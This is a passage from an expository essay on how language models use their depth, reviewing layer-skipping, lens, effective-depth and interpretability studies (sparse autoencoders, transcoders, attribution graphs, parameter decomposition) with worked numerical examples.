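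In the last stage, called "residual sharpening", "suppression neurons" predominate. These neurons strongly lower the logits of a few tokens. To test whether late layers make predictions more confident, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating blocks at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

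Lad and colleagues' account largely matches that of Csordás and colleagues on what late layers achieve, because ensembling and sharpening both work on the current prediction. But it treats these as specialised operations. Late layers contain kinds of neurons that are rare earlier, so they don't just repeat the work of the middle layers with smaller updates. Lad and colleagues also say the boundaries between stages are approximate, one layer can take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow other paths. The stages therefore describe averages over many tokens, and a late layer could still combine two facts for a particular token.

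### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of layers needed for a prediction varies from token to token. They used the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed as a more reliable version of the logit lens. The tuned lens applies a learned linear map and offset to a layer's state before the output step. The map and offset are trained to make the resulting prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

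At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing from word frequencies and then refining the guess with information from the context.

The guess may come from the lens more than from the model. A readout trained to match the final prediction will favour common words whenever the state contains little information, because those words are then most likely to be right. Gupta and colleagues tested for training bias by updating the lens on the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the lens's predictions at early layers. This makes it less likely that the guess is an artefact of overtraining on common tokens, but it doesn't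 show that later layers use the guess.

The differences between kinds of words are more informative. On average, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. Some of this gap would appear even if the early layers ignored the context. If the lens always gave "the" at layer 5, it would match the final prediction whenever that was "the". But this can't explain why nouns, verbs and adjectives reach the top rank so late.

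Recalled facts showed a clearer pattern. When Pythia-6.9B answered a question with a three-token name, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", for example, it needs far fewer layers to predict "City". Single-token answers reached the top rank around layer 15, earlier than the first token of a longer answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer name, but longer names may also be rarer and harder to recall.

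An intervention confirmed the lens results for multiple-choice questions. In those results, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rose to the top in the first half of the network, and the choice among them came later. The researchers took a state from a different task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it while the model was answering an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late layer. So by the later layers, the state at the answer position already determined which kind of answer the model would give.

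A late layer can refine the prediction by computing something new. We could call choosing between B and C refinement, since both are already leading candidates, but working out which one is correct may be the hardest part of the question. We can't tell from the answer's rank whether the layer computed anything new.

### Longer chains of relatives

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results, each step has to happen in a later layer than the results it uses. Longer chains should then need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's effect on later positions:

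$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to connect. They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests define difficulty too loosely and average over too many tokens. They used family stories like the one about Ann and Cara, with chains of 2 to 10 relations and single-token answers. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did poorly at the task.

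Curth and colleagues traced how information moves through the model by changing one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and running both versions. They then copied a single state from the original run into the changed one. If copying the state at the changed word restores the original prediction, later positions haven't yet received the necessary information from that word. If copying the state at the final position restores it, the information has already arrived there. In the longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers, so the model used more layers to combine the relations.

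A depth score could miss this kind of adaptation, because the additional layers come before the others. Suppose a short problem relies equally on layers 20 to 30 and a long one relies equally on layers 10 to 30. The long problem uses almost twice as many layers but has a lower depth score, 20 compared with 25.

The evidence for adaptive depth in pretrained models is still modest. The copying experiments by Curth and colleagues used at most 30 stories per setting, and only stories where changing the relation changed the model's prediction. With more complicated chains, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final position earlier.

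Their results also do not fully fit the idea that the last layers make the prediction more certain. In almost all the models, the total probability of family words fell in the final layers, and the predictions became less certain. Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer for up to half of the ten-relation stories at intermediate layers, but for only a tenth at the output, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. Here the last layers changed the answer, possibly because the model had learned to predict a different format.

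### Does the loss discourage deeper computation?

Training on a narrower target can change how a model uses its depth. Curth and colleagues further trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, computing the loss only on the answer token. When they updated all the weights, the models used far more of their layers to combine relations and reached the answers to longer chains in later layers. But these models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers updated only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their general ability and handled longer chains well, but their use of depth changed less.

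Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic. Models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers to work them out than models trained to predict the questions as well. They were also more accurate on longer multiplication and division problems, at 48% compared with 41%. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because question text is hard to predict, and assigning accurate probabilities to it uses some of the model's capacity.

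If they are right, the next-token loss partly explains why late layers concentrate on the current prediction, because it rewards accurate probabilities at every position, including positions where no chain of reasoning would help. But the evidence for the small transformers comes from inspecting four examples by eye. When the same researchers trained an existing Llama model further on arithmetic, limiting the loss to the answers made no difference. Both teams also changed the training text, so neither result isolates the loss as the cause of shallow computation in ordinary language models.

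### A law of equal improvement

The contributions measured by Csordás and colleagues fall around the middle of the network, but He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report that every layer improves the prediction by about the same factor. They take the states at one layer and fit a linear regression that predicts the next token, represented by its index number in the vocabulary. The "prediction residual" is the share of the variation that the regression fails to explain:

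$$\mathrm{PR}_\ell = \frac{\sum (x-\hat x)^2}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the index of the token that came next, $\hat x$ is the regression's estimate and $\bar x$ is the average index. They fit a new regression at each layer and find that

$$\mathrm{PR}_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1 .$$

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, with correlations between −0.983 and −0.997 for more than a dozen models. The pattern emerged during training, after about 8,000 steps in Pythia-1B. He and Su also found it in language models without ordinary attention, such as Mamba.

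In GPT-1, which has 12 layers, the factor $\rho$ is about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% from the first layer to the last ($0.993^{11}\approx0.93$). In larger models $\rho$ is even closer to 1, which fits the idea that deeper networks take smaller steps at each layer.

A token's index number is also a strange target for a regression. If "are" is token 400, "door" is token 9,000, and both are equally likely to come next, the regression may predict 4,700, which could be any word. The usual method of building a vocabulary tends to give common tokens low numbers, so the regression may partly measure how well a state predicts whether the next token is common or rare. When He and Su shuffled the vocabulary, the residual still tended to fall with depth but no longer followed the law clearly. For each model, they also chose whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest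 correlation. The general improvement with depth is therefore much better supported than the equal factor.

### How improvements can stay equal while updates shrink

Even if the law holds exactly, it doesn't contradict the drop in contributions, because the size of an update doesn't affect how well a refitted regression can use it. Suppose the value to predict is the sum of three unrelated parts, accounting for 50%, 25% and 25% of its variation. An early layer writes the first part into an empty direction of the stream, with a typical length of 10. A late layer writes the second part into another empty direction, with a typical length of 0.1. The regression gives the second direction a larger weight that compensates for its small size. The unexplained share falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, so each layer halves it, although the late update is a hundred times smaller.

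The later layers and the unembedding have fixed weights, so they can't be refit in this way. If they treat both directions alike, skipping the late layer will change the output far less than skipping the early one. With other weights, the late layer's small update could matter more than the early layer's large one. The regression also can't show whether any later position uses what the layer wrote.

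He and Su report the law for Llama 3 8B, and Csordás and colleagues found the drop in contributions in a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. We don't need to attribute the prediction to one half of the network, because more of the next token's index can become linearly readable at every layer while the layers' influence on one another declines.

### Fewer than two layers' worth of states

A different measure with the name "effective depth" gives startlingly low values. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compare the states at every pair of layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the 0-to-1 similarity score from the parity example. Their formula is equivalent to

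$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_\ell,H_m)},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H_\ell$ contains the states at layer $\ell$ for many passages, averaged over the tokens in each. If no two layers were alike, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be $L$, and if all of them were identical it would be 1. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30.

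This doesn't mean that the models use only one or two layers. Suppose every layer adds something completely unrelated to what the others add, with the same variability. The state at layer 2 still contains everything from layer 1, so the two are half alike, and in general the similarity between layers $\ell$ and $m$ is $\ell/m$ when $\ell$ is the smaller number. With three layers, the similarities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. Counting each pair in both orders and each layer with itself, they add up to 6, so $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $9/6 = 1.5$. For any number of layers, the result is

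$$F_L = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is always below 2. A 32-layer network in which every layer contributes something entirely different therefore has an effective depth of only 1.94.

Most trained models fall below even this value. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, has an effective depth of about 1.47, which is 24% lower. Gahtan and colleagues found such a gap in 15 of 16 models and traced it largely to correlation between the layers' updates. Accounting for the updates' different sizes or for the initial embedding didn't remove the gap. The effective depth they calculated from the measured update sizes and similarities was lower than that of the real models, so the correlations are more than enough to explain the gap.

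We would expect correlated updates if many layers adjust the same prediction, but layers that compute something new could also produce them. Two layers could both strengthen the representation of a passage's topic, which would make their updates mostly similar, while each also adds a small result of its own. The parity networks scored up to 0.98 despite computing different intermediate values. Rotations also don't affect the score, so a layer that rotated every state in the same way would appear to do nothing.

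A comparison with random weights shows that effective depth depends little on what a model has learned. An untrained network with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.1, which is lower than the trained model's, but in the Qwen3.5 family the trained models have lower values than the untrained ones. The Qwen3.5 models with the lowest effective depth relative to their number of layers also scored highest on MMLU, although they were larger and often deeper.

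### What each measure supports

The measurements answer different questions about a layer, so a single layer can look important by one and negligible by another.

| Finding | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| A layer's update is small compared with the stream | The layer changes the overall state only slightly |
| Skipping it alters the current prediction but not later ones | On the texts tested, the layer works mainly for its own position |
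| A benchmark score survives its removal | The remaining layers are enough for that benchmark |
| States in a shallow and a deep model match at the same relative depth | The two models share much of their large-scale structure |
| A lens gives the final answer from that layer on | The state already favours the answer |
| Longer problems spread the combining of facts over more layers | The model adapts its use of depth on that task |
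| A refitted regression improves | The state makes more of the chosen target linearly readable |
| States at different depths are very similar | The layers' updates accumulate, and may also be correlated |

The skipping experiments are the best evidence for refinement because they test what later positions depend on, but they cover few problems and mostly two model families. They also show that the later layers are not idle, since skipping one changes the current prediction. According to the 2026 work on family relations, a model's use of depth can vary with the problem, and further training can change it considerably without adding layers.

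## What must a method reproduce to show what a layer does?

Skipping a layer can show that a prediction depends on it, but not what the layer computes. To find that out, researchers often build and study a simplified version of part of the network. They can require this version to match the layer's state, the model's output, the step from the layer's input to its output, or the model's own weights. The choice matters because a close match in one respect can hide large errors in another.

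### Matching the state

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) copies a state $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the copy $\hat a$ and the usual training loss as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e),\qquad \hat a = D^\top f + b_d,\qquad L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \varphi\lVert f\rVert_1 .$$

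Each row of $D$ is a dictionary direction, and the matching entry of $f$ is its strength. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be off at a time. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a coefficient $\varphi$, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once.

This loss takes no account of what the later layers do with the state. Suppose a state has just two numbers. The first, $u$, is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second, $v$, is independently 0 or 1. The later layers ignore $u$ and turn $v$ into the logits $(4v-2,\,0)$, so the first token has a probability of 0.88 when $v$ is 1 and 0.12 when $v$ is 0. An SAE with only one feature has to give up one of the numbers and replace it with its average:

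| Number kept | Average reconstruction error | KL divergence at the output |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| $v$ | 25 | 0 |

A copy trained to minimize reconstruction error would keep $u$. It would account for 99% of the variance in the state but lose everything that affects the prediction. A real SAE has room for thousands of directions, but the sparsity penalty limits how many it uses at once, so large features can still displace useful ones. The problem is probably common, since most directions in a real state have little effect on any one prediction.

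Later findings suggest that SAEs do miss things the model needs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a test that replaced a single layer's state in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions were then only as good as they had been after 10% of its pretraining compute.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, tested whether the directions found by different methods matter for classifying a text. They picked the most influential token in each text, removed the direction a method assigned to it from the vector for the whole text, and checked whether a probe could still classify the text. On film reviews, removing an SAE's directions lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.3% in Llama-2-7B and 1.9% in Qwen2.5-3B, while removing directions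 found by simple clustering lowered it by 14% and 23%. But in RoBERTa, a masked-token model, removing the SAE's directions lowered accuracy by 75%, far more than removing the clustering directions did.

These results are only indirect evidence about what the models use, because the researchers measured a probe's accuracy instead of the models' own output. They also removed the directions that the SAE uses to detect a feature (the rows of $W_e$), which can differ from the directions it uses to rebuild the state.

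Even the features that an SAE finds can have misleading boundaries. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes "feature absorption", where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. This can leave a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Someone reading the dictionary might conclude that the layer doesn't treat New York as a US city, when the SAE has only divided the cities oddly.

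If an SAE reconstructs the states at layer 30 with a low error, we learn that those states are close to sums of a few directions. Braun and colleagues point out that those directions may reflect the structure of the text more than that of the network's computation. For example, if legal documents and recipes produce very different states, an SAE can reduce its error by separating them, whether or not the later layers use the difference.

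### Matching the output

To find the features that matter for predictions, Braun and colleagues put the copied state back into the model, ran the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and trained the SAE on the result:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y\,\|\,y) + \varphi\lVert f\rVert_1,$$

where $y$ is the model's original prediction and $\hat y$ is its prediction from the copy. In the example with two numbers, this "end-to-end" loss would keep $v$. A feature can also earn its place by improving the predictions at later positions, because those positions receive information from the copied states through attention.

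They trained SAEs on three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, with 46,080 dictionary directions at each layer. Then they compared SAEs that damaged the model's predictions by about the same amount:

| State entering layer | Active features, ordinary SAE | Active features, end-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 | 33.4 |
| 6 | 69.4 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 162.7 | 62.3 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active features as ordinary SAEs at every layer. Ordinary SAEs therefore use many of their features on parts of the state that matter little for the output. Automated tests showed no loss of interpretability, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

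The copies at layer 2 raised GPT-2's loss of 3.14 by about 0.02, while those at layers 6 and 10 raised it by 0.12 to 0.15. The copies at layer 10 raised the loss more than those at layer 2 even with about twice as many active features, so the state entering layer 10 was harder to summarise. This fits the curvature measurements, in which more directions affect the prediction as depth increases. But the difference in loss could also arise because ten layers remain to correct errors after the copy at layer 2, compared with two after the copy at layer 10.

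An end-to-end SAE can also produce the right output in a different way from the model. Suppose the later layers in the example read $v+w$ instead of $v$, where $w$ is a third number that is always 0 on real text. The SAE could move the value of $v$ into $w$, and every prediction would still be correct. A researcher would then find a feature along $w$, a direction that the model never uses.

Braun and colleagues found signs of such detours in GPT-2. Inserting an end-to-end SAE changed the states in later layers much more than inserting an ordinary SAE did, although the predictions were about as good. The end-to-end SAE's features also depended heavily on the random seed, whereas two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds learned similar features. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce the same outputs, just as many different circuits could explain one small XOR network.

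To discourage detours, they added a term that compares the states in later layers with the original ones:

$$L_{\text{downstream}} = \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a_k-a_k\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. When $v$ is 1, the original state has $(v,w)=(1,0)$, and the detour gives $(0,1)$. If the residual stream carries both numbers to the next layer, the detour adds 2 to the squared distance there.

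With this term, the states in the later layers were about as close to the original as with ordinary SAEs, and the features were similar across seeds. The SAEs still needed 36.2, 36.8 and 70.2 active features at the three layers, at most about half as many as ordinary SAEs.

But the added term can also bring back part of the first problem. The residual stream carries $u$ forward as well, so dropping it adds an average of 25 to the squared distance at the next layer, even though $u$ never affects the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may favour less important features. However, they found one unimportant direction that an ordinary SAE kept and the new version dropped, so the term didn't bring back the whole problem.

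A successful end-to-end SAE shows which distinctions in a deep layer's state are enough for the rest of the network to make its predictions, but not which layer computed them. The state entering layer 10 contains the outputs of all the layers below, so a feature in that state may have been computed in layer 3.

### Matching the layer's computation

A transcoder is a simplified version of a feed-forward block, trained to predict the block's output from its input using only a few active features. Each feature responds to one direction in the input and adds another direction to the output, so it describes a step of computation. In the parity network, an SAE could find a xor b in every state above the block that computes it. A transcoder feature for it would normally appear only at that block, because later blocks can leave the value in the stream without computing it again.

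Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of its feed-forward block, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k .$$

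JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises $\lVert\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\rVert^2$, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features.

This design makes computations easier to follow when many layers repeat the same step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders at each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features at layer 1.

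The simplification can misrepresent what a deep layer does. In the same example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version does not show this, so if the model works that way, the shorter account is wrong. More generally, a feature that reads the stream at layer 3 can supply part of the predicted output at layer 15. In the model, layer 15 has to compute that output from the state it receives, so the transcoder may place the computation much too early.

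Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an error of about 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

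They then replaced all the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model with the transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest predictions. Errors accumulate because earlier errors change the states that later transcoder layers receive.

### Building an attribution graph

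Before studying a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real block's output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. With these changes, the simplified model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt.

The fixed values also make the connections between features linear. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and acts on a target feature $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, its contribution is

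$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

For example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the input of a feature that makes the model output "Austin". If a feature for outputting a capital contributes 1.0 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input is 3.0. The features then explain five sixths of the input, and the sixth from the error term is unexplained.

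An attribution graph contains all these contributions, from the input tokens through the features and error terms to the output. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Researchers prune the parts with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand.

The graph has to predict the effects of interventions on the original model. An exact match on one prompt doesn't test the explanation, because the error terms guarantee it. Two networks can also produce the same activations on one input but respond differently when something changes.

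### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which wouldn't require a representation of Texas.

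The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then together activated features for saying "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

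For a more specific test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had only accompanied the answer, swapping them for the California features would not have changed it to "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the model can use an intermediate step within a single pass. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that step, because the direct route was also present and the intervention pushed features beyond their usual values. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fitted the model's usual computation less well. The test also doesn't show which layers carry out the two steps, because the groups contain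 cross-layer features.

The method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions. It holds the outputs of a range of layers at altered values, so the direct effects within that range must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final answer as their most important evidence.

Using the same method, Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku prepared for a word several positions ahead. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They also report that the model used the planned word to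 decide how to compose the line. They found such features in about half the poems they examined, but the transcoder may have missed them in some of the others.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model computes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs for open models. According to the interpretability site Neuronpedia, researchers at several other organisations have taken part in replications.

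Error terms are one reason for failure, because they feed into other nodes but the graph can't show where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software, scrambling the spelling and capital letters of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

A graph that treats attention as fixed also doesn't explain why attention selects particular information. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", and the model correctly predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" moved to the final position, but it leaves out the important step, which was to look for what had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that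 marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The transcoder can also match the model's activations without responding to changes in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the simplified model and the original, then compared their effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

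Predictions should be more reliable for late features than for early ones, as long as the transcoder has assigned the features to the right depth. A late feature's influence on the answer passes through only a few layers in which the two models can diverge, while an early feature's influence passes through many.

Other simplified models can mislead because they have too much computing power of their own. Garg and colleagues' main method uses a dictionary of discrete concepts to predict the states at a higher layer from those at a lower one. The predictor is itself a six-layer transformer that also receives the original lower-layer states, so it could do much of the computation without relying on the concepts. A good match would then show that the higher state is predictable from the lower one, but not that the model computes it through those concepts.

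### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and divides its weight matrices into simple pieces. Researchers then try to find which pieces each input needs. Take a layer that doubles one number and triples another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing the second piece changes nothing for the input (1, 0), because that piece has nothing to act on, but the layer needs both pieces for (1, 1).

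*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes an earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and its problems. Each component was a full set of weights, so a decomposition into 1,000 components needed about 1,000 times the model's memory. The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input, kept a fixed number of the most important ones, and trained them to reproduce the model's output. Other terms in the loss made the components add up to the original weights and kept them simple. But gradient estimates are often inaccurate, and the method worked only on toy models, where it found the right components only if researchers set the number of components kept to a value within a narrow range.

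Stochastic parameter decomposition needs less memory because it splits each matrix $W$ into pieces of the form $U_cV_c^\top$. Each piece responds to one direction in the input, $V_c$, and writes to one direction in the output, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

The method also replaces the gradient estimates with random ablations. A learned function gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each input, and training multiplies the piece by

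$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and the output should stay the same whatever that strength is. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{weights}}+\beta_1L_{\text{output}}+\beta_2L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c|^p .$$

The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The next two compare the altered model's output with the original model's. The second term does this with all the matrices altered at once, and the third with one altered at a time. The last term makes as many pieces as possible unimportant.

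Using random strengths reveals a mistake that full removal would miss. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so we might call both unimportant. But at strengths of 0.3 and 0.8, they lower the logit by 2.5. Both pieces need a high importance to prevent this.

The same test rules out a decomposition that just memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text, designed to produce the right output for that text alone. Each piece would work perfectly with all the others switched off, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. If the other pieces were set to random strengths instead, they would interfere and spoil the prediction.

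Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models in this way, including some that the earlier method couldn't handle. But when there are thousands of pieces, random tests are unlikely to find the most damaging combination. The 2026 paper therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the strengths that change the output most. The resulting method is called adversarial parameter decomposition.

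### A whole language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversarial method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier work had applied parameter decomposition to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a whole language model. The decomposition left out the embedding and unembedding. It had about 10,000 pieces in use and needed an average of 205 at each position:

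| Layer | Pieces in use | Pieces needed per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The last layer accounted for 45% of the pieces needed at a position, so it is unlikely to be idle. But the count doesn't show whether those pieces compute something new or adjust an existing prediction.

In one of their examples, the model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Attention in layer 2 brings information about the opening bracket to the final position. Feed-forward pieces in layers 2 and 3 then raise the probability of the matching closing bracket. Removing the main piece from either layer lowered the probability to 0.24 or less, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket.

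These late components seem to determine the type of closing bracket after the model has computed that one is needed. This requires the layers to use the identity of a symbol several positions back, even though we could call it refining the prediction.

The example also shows why matching the output isn't enough. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that predicted the right bracket when they reduced the other pieces according to their estimated importance. When they instead searched for strengths of the other pieces that would damage the prediction, it failed completely. For a shorter version of the prompt, "< u", a graph pruned to withstand this search needed 162 pieces. The 14 pieces include some important steps but leave out much of what the prediction depends on.

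### Attention heads and feature splitting

Unlike attribution graphs with fixed attention, a decomposition of the weights can help explain where attention goes. Many models have a "previous token head" that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In layer 1 of this model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that produced this behaviour across several heads. One affects what a position looks for, and the other affects what it offers to later positions. Removing the first greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of its kind had little effect. Studying each head separately would have split this computation into parts.

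The weight pieces also avoid much of the "feature splitting" that affects transcoders, which often divide a general feature into narrower ones when given a larger dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The number of weight pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available grew eightfold.

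The random strengths explain the difference. Suppose training replaced one piece with ten near-copies, each able to do the whole job, and only one were labeled important. The other nine would have an average strength of about one half, so together they would add 4.5 times the correct output and increase the loss.

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method in its usual way, the weight pieces from parameter decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But transcoders are usually trained to match activations, while parameter decomposition is trained on outputs. Parameter decomposition's advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objectives, although the transcoders then did worse on tests that differed from their training.

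### How much agreement is enough?

The language model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. With every piece at full strength, the decomposition has a loss of 2.72, so the pieces add up to almost the same network. Setting the unimportant pieces to random strengths raises the loss to 2.84, which the original model reached after about 27% of its training compute. Removing them and keeping every piece with an importance above zero gives 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12%. The pieces called unimportant therefore still contribute to the predictions, even if each contributes very little.

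Searching for damaging strengths uncovers larger failures. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, by which point changing only the supposedly unimportant pieces had destroyed the model's behaviour.

It isn't clear how well a correct decomposition should withstand this search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance could be too strict, because the search can combine tiny effects from many unused parts of the network in a way that real text never would. They suggest testing the changes researchers might make, on the texts they care about. That is sensible for practical work, but an account of a layer tested this way may hold only for a particular range of inputs and interventions.

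Bushnaq and colleagues tried one edit by hand, meant to make the model turn all emoticons into surprised faces. They found a piece of the decomposition in layer 2 that responded to the first character of an emoticon, and changed its output so that the model would predict "o". The edit worked, but it had more side effects than a small weight update trained on 947 examples. They also say that they chose an unusually favourable case. The test shows that they understood the effect of this piece well enough to redirect it, but not that they understood the rest of the decomposition equally well.

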